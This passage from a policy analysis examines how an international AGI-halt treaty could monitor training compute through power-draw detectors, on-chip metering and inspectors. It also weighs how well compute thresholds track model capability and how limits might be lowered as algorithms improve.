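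| Kimpson and colleagues, whole building | Simulated | Found at least 96% in five-minute windows, with 1% false alarms | Found 87% of runs within a day for the best disguise |

Disguise also reduced training speed, by between 28 and 69 per cent in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. The best disguise against the building-level detector increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93 per cent, although Kimpson and colleagues measured this only on a very small model.

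These results are better than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024, when they thought states could probably defeat classification based on power use. But the results fall far short of a test on a real cluster whose operator has a government's resources. Kimpson ran one small model on one chip, and the detector depends on clean reference recordings. When he added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to control the reference recordings closely.

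False alarms also increase with the number of chips. At Kimpson's rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour. One alarm is far too few to establish a reliable rate, but a program that halted a site at every alarm would still be useless. It could wait until hundreds of chips triggered alarms at the same time, as they would in a large training run, but that would help only if the false alarms were independent.

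Detecting training is also different from measuring how much has been done. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, rollouts took about three-quarters of the operations. Rollouts are a form of inference, so a detector that looks for parameter updates would probably classify them as ordinary service. The building-level detector has a similar problem because small permitted runs also produce pulses.

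A detector could therefore enforce a rule that a site may only serve models, since any training there would break the rule. Limits on the data flowing between groups of chips might enforce it more directly. MIRI's draft allows small training runs, so under that draft detecting training would be a reason to inspect, and inspectors would have to get the size of the run from the accounts.

### Records from the chip itself

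Each chip could instead count its own operations. The H100 already has counters that do this, but NVIDIA designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. Ansari considers these counters the weakest option against a determined adversary. Rahman and Tajdari's method has the same weakness, since it works against a chip's owner only if the owner cannot falsify the readings.

Engineers have proposed two sturdier designs. One spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each of which deducts from a licensed allowance of computation. The other puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors every instruction and all the data going in and out. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out how much the second design would slow the chip.

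Ansari quotes an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and another four years for it to spread widely enough. But in 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version of the guarantee processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Progress since then has been slow. In April 2026, Ansari still listed on-chip metering as needing research and development, citing the lack of working prototypes. Later that year, Kimpson and colleagues wrote in their study of power draw that tamper-resistant ways to read a chip's counters did not yet exist. By Aarne and colleagues' estimate, a project started at the end of 2026 would finish development between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and the chips would become widespread between 2032 and 2034.

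Ansari would accept less than perfect security. Hardware that reliably shows when somebody has tampered with it may be enough, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors use.

### Inspectors and informants

A treaty that had to start sooner would rely mainly on people. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for immature technology, and that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Baker and colleagues add staff interviews, whistleblower protection, and ordinary intelligence work, all of which need little preparation. They expect operators to be able to get around the technical methods until research has advanced substantially.

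How well informants would work is uncertain and depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are, and how well they lie. An informant is also more likely to know that a secret training run exists than how many operations it has used. This evidence is nearly useless to an automated monitor, because a person has to judge whether the informant is telling the truth.

### When should the trigger fire?

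A trigger can act on the declared plan, on a running total, or on evidence that a run has already crossed the line.

A developer's training plan gives the earliest warning. Under MIRI's approval procedure, for example, the authorities can refuse a run that would exceed 10^24 operations before it begins. This works only if developers declare their runs honestly.

A running total of computation can reveal when a training run exceeds its planned size. Ansari reports that Egan and Heim have proposed that cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold. The usefulness of a warning depends on how soon the run will reach the threshold. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s take about 70 hours to reach 10^24 operations, so a warning at the halfway point leaves 35 hours. With 100,000 chips, it leaves three and a half hours. If the threshold were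 10^26, 100,000 chips would take 29 days to reach it, and the halfway warning would leave about two weeks.

Inspectors could do a lot in two weeks but very little in three and a half hours. With a limit as low as MIRI's, a running total on a large cluster is useful mainly if a system can use it to stop the chips automatically. Otherwise, the authorities have to decide at the planning stage whether to allow the training run, then use the total to check that the developer keeps to the plan.

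Re-run samples, traffic audits and most informants' reports would usually reveal a violation only after the model already exists. They can still justify punishment, and the prospect of being caught may deter some developers.

A monitor could also act when evidence disappears. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a presumed violation, and that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a breach. For compute, the trigger might be a broken seal, a meter that stops reporting, or more unexplained chip-hours than a forbidden run would need. A monitor can detect all of these without knowing how many operations anyone has performed. Meters also fail for innocent reasons, so the sensible first response would be an inspection within hours. The operator might have to pause the chips until the inspection is complete.

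## How closely does training compute track dangerous capability?

The number of operations used to train a model matters for a ban only if it helps predict what the finished model will be able to do. Researchers can use this number to predict the model's error in guessing text quite accurately. They can predict its test scores much less well, and they have almost no data connecting test scores with catastrophe.

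### Scaling laws

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its prediction error, which researchers call the loss, is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. A scaling law is an equation, fitted to past training runs, that relates this error to the number of operations. A common form is:

> error = E + A × C^(−b)

C is the number of training operations. E is the error that would remain however long training went on, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A and b are constants that researchers estimate from a series of training runs. If b were 0.05, each tenfold increase in operations would cut the error above E by about 11 per cent.

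Companies use these equations for planning by training several small models, fitting the curve, and estimating the likely error of a much more expensive one. This works when all the models use the same algorithms and quality of data. MIRI points out that this condition fails for the field as a whole, because algorithms and data quality are both improving quickly. If a halt also froze research, the curves might become a reliable guide to what a given number of operations can achieve, but negotiators would have to choose the limit before the freeze.

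Meta's Llama 3 models come close to a controlled experiment on how training compute affects capability. Meta released eight text-only versions, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months of 2024, so its methods probably changed little between them. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow used the models' benchmark scores to estimate how much better OpenAI's GPT-4.5 should be than GPT-4, which had a tenth of the pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the estimate.

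### From prediction error to test scores

Low prediction error indicates danger only if it can be linked to practical abilities. Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that researchers have confirmed scaling laws only for prediction error. Coding ability has risen fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have improved erratically or seemed to appear suddenly. Many published scaling laws are also based on fewer than 100 models.

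Heim and Koessler accept that the connection between training compute and capability is uneven. On some tasks larger models did worse than smaller ones, although on some of those tasks still larger models did better again. They attribute part of the suddenness of some gains to how tests are scored. If only an exactly correct answer to a maths problem earns a mark, a model can improve steadily for a long time while its score stays at zero. This doesn't solve the problem for people monitoring models, since a dangerous ability may also be useless until every step works.

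### From test scores to danger

MIRI warns that benchmarks often match real-world use poorly and that testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do. Heim and Koessler note that harm also depends on conditions outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse AI, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society copes with attacks and accidents. In Hooker's example, a compute threshold treats two models with the same operation count alike, even though only one has had safety training.

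An early test of whether compute tracks danger came from biology. A model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded Executive Order 14110's threshold for biological models by a factor of six, yet Hooker saw no clear sign that it was riskier than earlier ones. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute is the right measure for specialised biological tools. These tools need about a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models, and their abilities depend much more on data quality.

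Some of these complications matter less for a ban on AGI. The number of would-be attackers affects the risk from a model that helps people make weapons, but hardly affects the risk from a superintelligent system that nobody can control. The ban depends mainly on the connection between compute and capability, but the relevant capability is superintelligence, and there are no past examples of it to fit a curve to.

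### A filter or a verdict?

Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter by comparing it with the alternatives. Risk estimates and capability tests track danger more closely, but they take far more work. Parameters are easy to count, but a developer can change their number considerably without much effect on what the model can do. Regulators use similar filters elsewhere. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that until government agencies can evaluate AI systems well, compute and cost may be the only workable proxies.

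The best evidence that training compute tracks capability was the record up to GPT-4. Smaller models sometimes beat larger ones, but Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article written when GPT-4 was current, could still claim that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute.

Hooker, who then headed the AI company Cohere's research lab, emphasises the exceptions. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent as many parameters. On a public leaderboard, the average best score of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 39 to 77 per cent in about two years. She credits better data, better post-training and new model designs, all of which can raise ability with little or no extra training compute. She argues that a fixed threshold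 would therefore miss a growing number of capable models, whereas fixed limits work for blood alcohol or birth weight because those distributions hardly change from year to year. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a short version of her case for policymakers, adds that a threshold might encourage developers to game it instead of reducing risk.

The examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because they compare parameters, but a threshold counts operations. By the usual formula, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, while training a 176-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens takes only 4.2 × 10^23. So a small model may beat a large one partly because its developer trained it with more compute. Hooker's complaint that rules did not specify how to count operations is also weaker now, because the European Commission's 2025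 guidelines settle many of the details.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misunderstands the purpose of thresholds, which is to act as an initial filter whose false alarms later tests can correct. They expect the link between compute and risk to weaken slowly enough for regulators to revise the threshold. They cite estimates that post-training improvements can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, and suggest that regulators could add a safety margin of about tenfold. But they doubt that such improvements could make up for a gap of several orders of magnitude in training compute.

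Their reply does not apply to a ban, which uses compute to decide the outcome. Heim and Koessler hold that, other things being equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. They would rely on compute alone mainly where the threshold is high enough to affect only a few wealthy companies. MIRI's draft combines the strictest requirement with the lowest threshold, and MIRI estimates that a run at that limit costs only around a million dollars. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* similarly defends thresholds most strongly for registration, and calls for a careful weighing of the costs and benefits of rules that stop companies from deploying a model.

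### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's 2025 releases broke the pattern that defenders of thresholds had relied on. Each main version of GPT had used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations of pre-training to continue the trend. But Epoch AI explains that it probably used less total training compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding.

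The explanation is a change in post-training. Until recently, developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways of training models to reason that made additional post-training at least as valuable as additional pre-training. With these methods, a developer could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that cost $20 million in pre-training and $2 million in post-training with the new methods matches one that cost $200 million in pre-training and $2 million in post-training with the old methods. Epoch AI bases the factor of ten on limited data, and the factor varies between benchmarks.

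OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, the post-training data and the compute for experiments, and was under pressure from competitors. Scaling laws hold only for fixed methods, so the episode does not contradict them. It shows that a model trained with less compute can be more capable, even when both models come from the same company within a single year. A training compute limit set between the two models would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable GPT-5.

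Other companies' models showed the same tendency. Most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, although the largest runs were growing fivefold each year. Some, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, used more but did not clearly outperform their best rivals. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected the tendency to be temporary because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon take up a large part of total training compute. It also thought OpenAI's next flagship model would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

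### How much ability varies at equal compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much compute matters across 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. They modelled each score as a function of the model's training operations, release period and developer, plus a remainder specific to the model. A tenfold increase in operations multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, so a model that gets half the questions right would reach 69 per cent.

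Compute explained 32 per cent of the variation in scores across all the models, and 45 per cent among the major developers. The remainder specific to each model explained between 32 and 47 per cent, depending on the sample. Even after allowing for developer and release period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much compute as one at the 90th to reach the same score. By the same equation, a 41-fold difference in efficiency corresponds to the difference between a score of 40 per cent and one of about 70. On a test of difficult mathematics, the efficiency difference was 186-fold. Some of this probably reflects specialisation, since a model tuned for other work may do badly on an academic exam.

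The same research gives a much higher figure for the frontier, where compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance. This is a different kind of statistic, which comes from breaking down the score of the best model in each of two periods, Llama 2 70B at the start and GPT-4.5 at the end. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's operation count, so the later breakdown relies on an estimate. Compute dominates because it grew nearly 5,000-fold between the two models, far more than anything else did. A 41-fold difference in efficiency hardly shows across that range, but it matters a great deal when two models are close to the same legal limit.

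For a ban, the average model is less important than the best one that somebody could build within the limit. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated this ceiling from several thousand models. For each benchmark, they looked for the score that 98 per cent of models with a given amount of pre-training compute do not exceed, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

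> ceiling = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + β × log₁₀ C))

C is again the number of operations, here for pre-training only, and the other letters are constants. As C increases, the ceiling rises from y₀ and levels off at y₀ + L. At 10^24 operations, MIRI's limit for a training run, Zhang and colleagues found these ceilings:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Ceiling at 10^24 operations | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
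| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Some early rise |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning problems | 70% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 56% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 54% | Rising |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Stable |

Models trained with more compute often failed to score higher than models trained with less, especially before post-training, but the highest scores reached at each level of compute rose much more consistently. This is the best evidence that a compute limit can restrain capability. A developer under the limit may fall far short of the highest scores for that amount of compute, but is unlikely to do much better than them with current methods.

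However, Zhang and colleagues tested stability only by fitting the curve to models from one period and checking it against models from the next three months. On the four stable benchmarks, at most about 4 per cent of the newer models exceeded the ceiling, against an expected 2 per cent. That rules out a sudden jump but not a slow drift over several years. Mathematics, where the ceiling was not stable, is also more relevant to AI research than recalling facts is. The ceiling also applies only to models as tested. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), more computation during use can make a model from below a training threshold as powerful as one from above it.

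New abilities also spread quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* includes an estimate that any ability that appears at the frontier will probably be widely available in less than a year, through open models that run on a personal computer. These models must be small, but training them may still take a great many operations, so the estimate doesn't show how fast the training compute needed for those abilities falls.

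### Where should a prohibition sit?

A regulator can set a compute threshold above, among or below the largest existing models. In 2024, Heim and Koessler placed the range below the largest models at 10^24 to 10^25 operations, and called a threshold there very cautious. MIRI's limit of 10^24 has become even more cautious since then, because the largest training runs grew to an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations in 2025, about 500 times the limit.

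MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how many operations it takes to train a superintelligence, or a system that could do AI research by itself. Its team also thought that the frontier models of late 2025 might be close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and there were anecdotal reports of AI speeding up AI development inside the companies. Given this uncertainty, the team would keep new models below the existing frontier. It also allowed for the one or two years a treaty might take to come into force, during which the compute needed for a given ability would fall about threefold each year, or faster.

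This reasoning supports a limit somewhere below the frontier, but not 10^24 in particular. Hooker complained that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a larger or smaller number, and MIRI's choice has the same weakness. MIRI says that it is not committed to the number and that its limits are gambles. One gamble is that 10^24 operations are too few to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that existed before the treaty. The other is that 10^22 operations, the level at which monitoring begins, are too few even with algorithms developed illegally afterwards.

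One objection to MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations is that developers have already trained many models above it and none has caused a catastrophe. If runs of 5 × 10^26 were safe, negotiators could set the limit ten times lower, at 5 × 10^25, to allow for better algorithms, and it would still be fifty times MIRI's. MIRI's team partly accepted the premise, writing that the frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense.

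But a safe record shows only that particular models, built with the methods of their day, did not cause a catastrophe. A more efficient developer might get much more out of the same compute, and later methods might add to that. Two years of algorithmic progress at a factor of three per year would make each operation 9 times as effective. Multiplying that by the 41-fold difference in efficiency between models gives a rough estimate of the margin needed, about 370, which is not far below the factor of 500 between MIRI's limit and the largest runs. A tenfold margin would not cover even the difference between models.

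The calculation probably overstates the danger, because it compares an unusually efficient model with an unusually inefficient one and assumes that efficiency on an academic exam carries over to dangerous abilities. But the frontier models that set the safe record may also have been inefficient. Mertens and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 used its compute relatively poorly by OpenAI's own standards. A several-hundredfold margin is therefore less excessive than it looks, although the estimate is too uncertain to justify choosing 10^24 over 10^25.

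MIRI's limit may instead be far too high. One reader of the team's explanation thought it possible that 10^20 operations would be enough for superintelligence. A single H100 can perform that many in about 28 hours at full speed. The reader thought enforcing a limit that low would be hopelessly impractical, so they argued for a plan that does not depend on it. If the reader is right, no compute threshold would prevent superintelligence for long, and a ban would have to rely on restricting research or on something else.

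Practical considerations also limit how low the threshold can go. MIRI put its monitoring level at 10^22 operations partly so that hobbyists and other ordinary users would not cross it by accident. Monitoring also becomes easier as the threshold rises, since inspectors would notice 100,000 chips running 10^26 operations much sooner than 1,000 chips running 10^24. MIRI's team gave ease of monitoring little weight. Someone who thinks 10^25 is about as safe as 10^24 should give it more, because a limit that inspectors can enforce may prevent a greater number of dangerous runs than a stricter one they cannot.

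### Lines that move with the frontier

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as companies spend more on training and each operation gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Its median for 10^26 is 81, and it projects that the number added each year will keep growing. The forecast dates from April 2025, before GPT-5, and may prove too high if developers continue to get better results from smaller runs.

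An oversight agency would need more staff and money to handle this growth. One solution is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. A rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute would catch a median of 14 to 16 models a year, according to the same forecast. Hooker's proposal to examine the top 5 to 10 per cent of each year's models, ranked by an index of several measures, would have a similar effect. It resembles the EU's practice of defining the risk of poverty relative to median income. Heim and Koessler also discuss thresholds that move automatically, but they want regulators to be able to correct them.

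A relative threshold suits oversight because the agency has limited staff and wants to study the most advanced models, whatever their size. A halt, by contrast, is meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of dangerous capability, and a model above that level is dangerous even if someone else has trained a larger one. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI reported for the largest training runs, a limit set at a tenth of the record would rise 125-fold in three years. Each new record would raise the limit for every other developer, while better algorithms reduced the compute needed to reach the dangerous level.

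If a halt worked, the record for the largest training run would stop rising, and a limit set as a fraction of that record would stay where it was when the halt began. With a record of 5 × 10^26 operations, a limit of one tenth would be 5 × 10^25, a number that depends on what companies could afford in 2025 and is unrelated to danger. To enforce the limit, inspectors would also have to know the size of the largest run in the world, and a developer with a secret project would have a strong incentive to hide how large its run was.

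If a treaty to halt AGI development took effect at the end of 2028, the 165 models in the forecast's median projection would already exist, and a limit on new training runs would not remove them.

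## Can the line be adjusted for better algorithms?

Rule-writers could correct a limit on training operations for better methods by using effective compute, which is the product of two numbers:

> effective compute = C × E

C is the number of operations in a training run. E is the efficiency of the training methods: how many times fewer operations they need than the methods of a reference year to reach the same performance. (It has nothing to do with the E in the scaling law above.) The reference year's methods have an E of 1. If E grows by a factor of g each year, a rule that holds effective compute constant must lower the limit on raw operations at the same rate:

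> limit after t years = starting limit ÷ g^t

The formula is easy to apply once somebody has settled on g, but published estimates run from about 2 to 60.

Authors also differ over what to include. E covers anything that saves training operations, so it includes better data as well as better algorithms, although most researchers call all of it "algorithmic progress". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "effective compute" more broadly, for the combined growth from better chips, larger investment and better algorithms, which it puts at about tenfold a year. A limit on operations already restricts what a developer can do with better chips and a bigger budget, so it needs correcting only for better methods.

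### How researchers estimate the rate

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected the prediction errors of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of English text, and fitted a scaling law with one addition. They assumed that better methods have the same effect as a larger model and a larger dataset:

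> effective parameters = parameters × e^(a × years)
>
> effective data = training tokens × e^(b × years)

They then found the values of a and b that best explained why newer models made smaller errors than older ones of the same size. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so effective compute grows at the combined rate a + b. They estimated that the operations needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, a factor of 2.7 a year, which later authors usually round to 3. The 95 per cent confidence interval, 4.5 to 14.3 months, corresponds to a factor of 1.8 to 6.3 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of roughly 2 to 6, citing a 2024 study.

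This estimate covers only pre-training. Developers' budgets grew while their methods improved, so the data cannot cleanly separate the two effects. The fit also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

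Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of prediction errors. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then described each model by:

> capability = k × ln(C) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from additional compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way, so that differences in capability came from compute. Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama with four models each, and their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The operations needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

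> e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Because k is in the exponent, a small error in it has a large effect on the estimate. The first two Llama families gave values of 0.18 and 0.20, which lead to estimates that methods improved 5-fold and 4-fold a year. Llama 3.1 gave 0.12, which leads to 20-fold. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it, so their full range runs from 1, which would mean no improvement, to 50.

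MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) addresses the narrower question of how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once some model has reached it. The author sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, he identified the models that reached it with fewer operations than any before them, and measured how fast this minimum fell. The median across levels was a factor of 16 a year. An average weighted toward the levels he trusted was 57, which he rounds to 60.

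The estimates for individual levels ranged from 2 times a year to about 30,000. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that two inefficiently trained models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the result. The critic withdrew the claim because removing them lowered the average only to 44 and left the median at 16. The critic still thought the wide range made the method unreliable, and added that newer models may be better tuned to benchmarks and often compute for longer before answering. Even so, the critic expected the compute needed for one high score to fall by a factor of about 13 between September 2025 and September 2026, while the author expected a factor of 20. Both agreed that a factor of 3 was too low for catch-up progress.

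A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba supports this. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute, and did better on tests. A tenfold reduction in that time is equivalent to about a 40-fold reduction per year, though one pair of models cannot establish a trend.

### Gains that depend on scale

All these studies infer progress from models that developers happened to train. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, instead trained small models with old and new methods and compared them. They compared the LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017, with the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They also tested smaller changes that researchers had made to transformers since 2017.

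Most of the algorithmic changes saved little compute. At small scale, all of them together, including the switch to the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap.

Better algorithms have reduced the computation needed for training by a larger factor in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the total progress since the LSTM at about 20-fold for a run of 10^16 operations and 3,360-fold for one of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a size typical of notable models in 2023. The larger figure amounts to a factor of 2.1 a year since 2012. They attribute most of this progress to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which bring greater benefits at larger scale.

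If they are right, E depends on the size of the run. The same 2023 methods have an E of about 20 in a small run and 3,360 in a large one. That also undermines the simple product C × E, which is valid only if better methods help equally at every scale, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out.

The evidence for this is thin at the scales a treaty would regulate. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, so the result for 2023 is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test data quality or recent post-training, which may account for much of the progress since 2023. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and considers better data a more likely explanation than gains from scale.

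### The two-year example

Estimates from 2026 still differ. Epoch AI's best guess is 10 times a year when post-training is included, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50, and its author warns that his answer might change from day to day. Mertens and colleagues found that improvements shared by all developers made compute 7.5 times as effective over their study period, or about 2.3 times a year. Their figure is low partly because they counted the advantages of particular developers and models separately. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still uses the 8.4-month halving time from 2024 as one of the four estimates it pools.

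If a treaty starts with MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations, it must lower that limit by a factor of g² over two years to keep the permitted capability constant, where g is the factor by which better algorithms reduce the operations needed each year.

| Estimate | Basis | Improvement per year | Limit after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Old and new methods, re-run | 2.1 | 2.3 × 10^23 |
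| Mertens and colleagues | Test scores, shared improvements only | 2.3 | 1.9 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Prediction error | 3 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Many benchmarks combined | 6 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| Epoch AI | Judgement from several studies | 10 | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| MIRI, median | Catching up with an existing capability | 16 | 3.9 × 10^21 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up with an existing capability | 60 | 2.8 × 10^20 |

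The highest and lowest adjusted limits differ by a factor of about 800. If algorithms improve 10-fold a year, the limit would fall to the level at which monitoring begins under MIRI's draft. If they improve 60-fold a year, one H100 running at full speed could exceed the limit in little more than three days, so even tiny clusters would matter. Choosing one study would not remove the uncertainty, because the 2025 benchmark study's range of 1 to 50 times a year would put the limit anywhere from 10^24, where it started, to 4 × 10^20.

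### Which rate matters for a ban?

The catch-up rate describes abilities that some model already has. A developer trying to match that model can train on its outputs, which saves much compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of a larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the compute used to train the larger model. But imitation alone cannot produce a model better than the best one available to imitate.

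A ban on AGI aims to prevent capabilities that no model has yet, so developers would have no model to copy. A factor of 60 therefore probably overstates how quickly a training run below the limit could produce the first dangerous system. The factor is a better guide for abilities that the strongest existing models may already have, such as helping novices make weapons, where the concern is that many more people could train such a model.

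The lower estimates may be too low for current methods, because none of them fully captures post-training. They may also be too high for progress under a ban, because they come from years when compute was growing rapidly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that rising compute may have caused some of the apparent progress in software, or at least made it possible. A ban would stop that growth, and methods that help mainly in ever larger runs would yield fewer new gains.

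If research continues freely, algorithmic progress of 3 to 10 times a year is a more reasonable planning range for a first dangerous system than 60 times a year. A planner who sets the limit using the middle of that range still has a real chance of being wrong by a factor of ten within two years.

### Effective compute as a trigger

An inspector could not work out how efficient a particular run is from even a perfect estimate of average progress. According to Mertens and colleagues, one developer's methods can need up to 61 times as much compute as another's to reach the same capability. The inspector therefore needs the E of the specific run.

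One way to get it is to test the finished model and work out how many operations the reference year's methods would have needed to reach the same score. Dividing this by the operations actually used gives E. But multiplying by C then cancels the division:

> C × E = C × (reference operations ÷ C) = reference operations

Measured this way, effective compute is a capability score expressed in operations, and it no longer depends on how many operations the developer actually used. Like any other capability test, it comes too late for a ban.

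The alternative is to predict E from the training methods before the run. The developer would have to reveal its code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. Mertens and colleagues found that a meaningful part of the efficiency gains belongs to individual companies and does not spread quickly to others. Even with full access, an inspector would need to train small models with and without the new methods to see how much they help. If the benefit grows with scale, this test would understate it. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods make small models worse and large ones better.

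The answer would also depend on the task and on the methods chosen as the reference. Over the period in which shared improvements made compute 7.5 times as effective, the compute needed to reach some modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000, so no single E describes both. On the reference, Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. Inspectors using different references could therefore disagree about whether the limit needed to move.

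A treaty could settle these choices by naming one benchmark and one reference method. Developers would then have a reason to keep their scores on that benchmark low, and the benchmark might have little to do with danger.

The available estimates of algorithmic progress can be rough. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy contains an estimate that post-training improves by a factor of 3 a year, which Anthropic describes as informal and does not explain. A company can plan its own safety tests around such a figure because it knows its methods and can correct the estimate when the results come in. A government accused of breaking a treaty would reasonably demand stronger evidence.

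An automated monitor could do the multiplication, but it would have to get E from somebody else, so the decision to act would depend on that estimate. Effective compute is more useful for negotiating where to set a limit than for checking whether a run has crossed it.

### A falling limit

Negotiators could account for expected progress in algorithms by agreeing in the treaty to lower the limit on set dates. The monitor would then need to know only C and the date. Developers would know the rules in advance, and nobody would have to disclose any methods.

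Existing law offers no model for lowering the threshold as algorithms improve. Ansari notes that the EU AI Act allows changes to its threshold but has no formula for adjusting it automatically. The proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 would also move it in the opposite direction, which suits oversight but not a ban.

The size of each reduction in the limit matters as much as the overall rate. If efficiency grows sixfold in a year and the limit falls only once a year, a developer can use six times as much effective compute on the last day as on the first. Each limit must therefore be low enough to account for the efficiency expected at the end of its period. More frequent reductions lessen this problem, but if efficiency grows 60-fold in a year, it still rises by 41 per cent in a month. The rule must also specify whether a training run has to meet the limit in force when it starts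 or when it ends.

A limit that falls on a fixed schedule will forbid harmless work if algorithms improve more slowly than the negotiators assumed, or permit dangerous work if they improve faster. MIRI's draft instead lets the parties change its thresholds after the agreement takes effect, so they could respond to new measurements. But the best evidence of a large gain in efficiency is a capable model that somebody has already trained with little computing power, so their response could come too late. Automatic scheduled cuts, combined with a power to make further cuts at any time, would work better than either alone. Cancelling a cut should be harder than adding one, because the parties would face constant pressure to allow more computing power.

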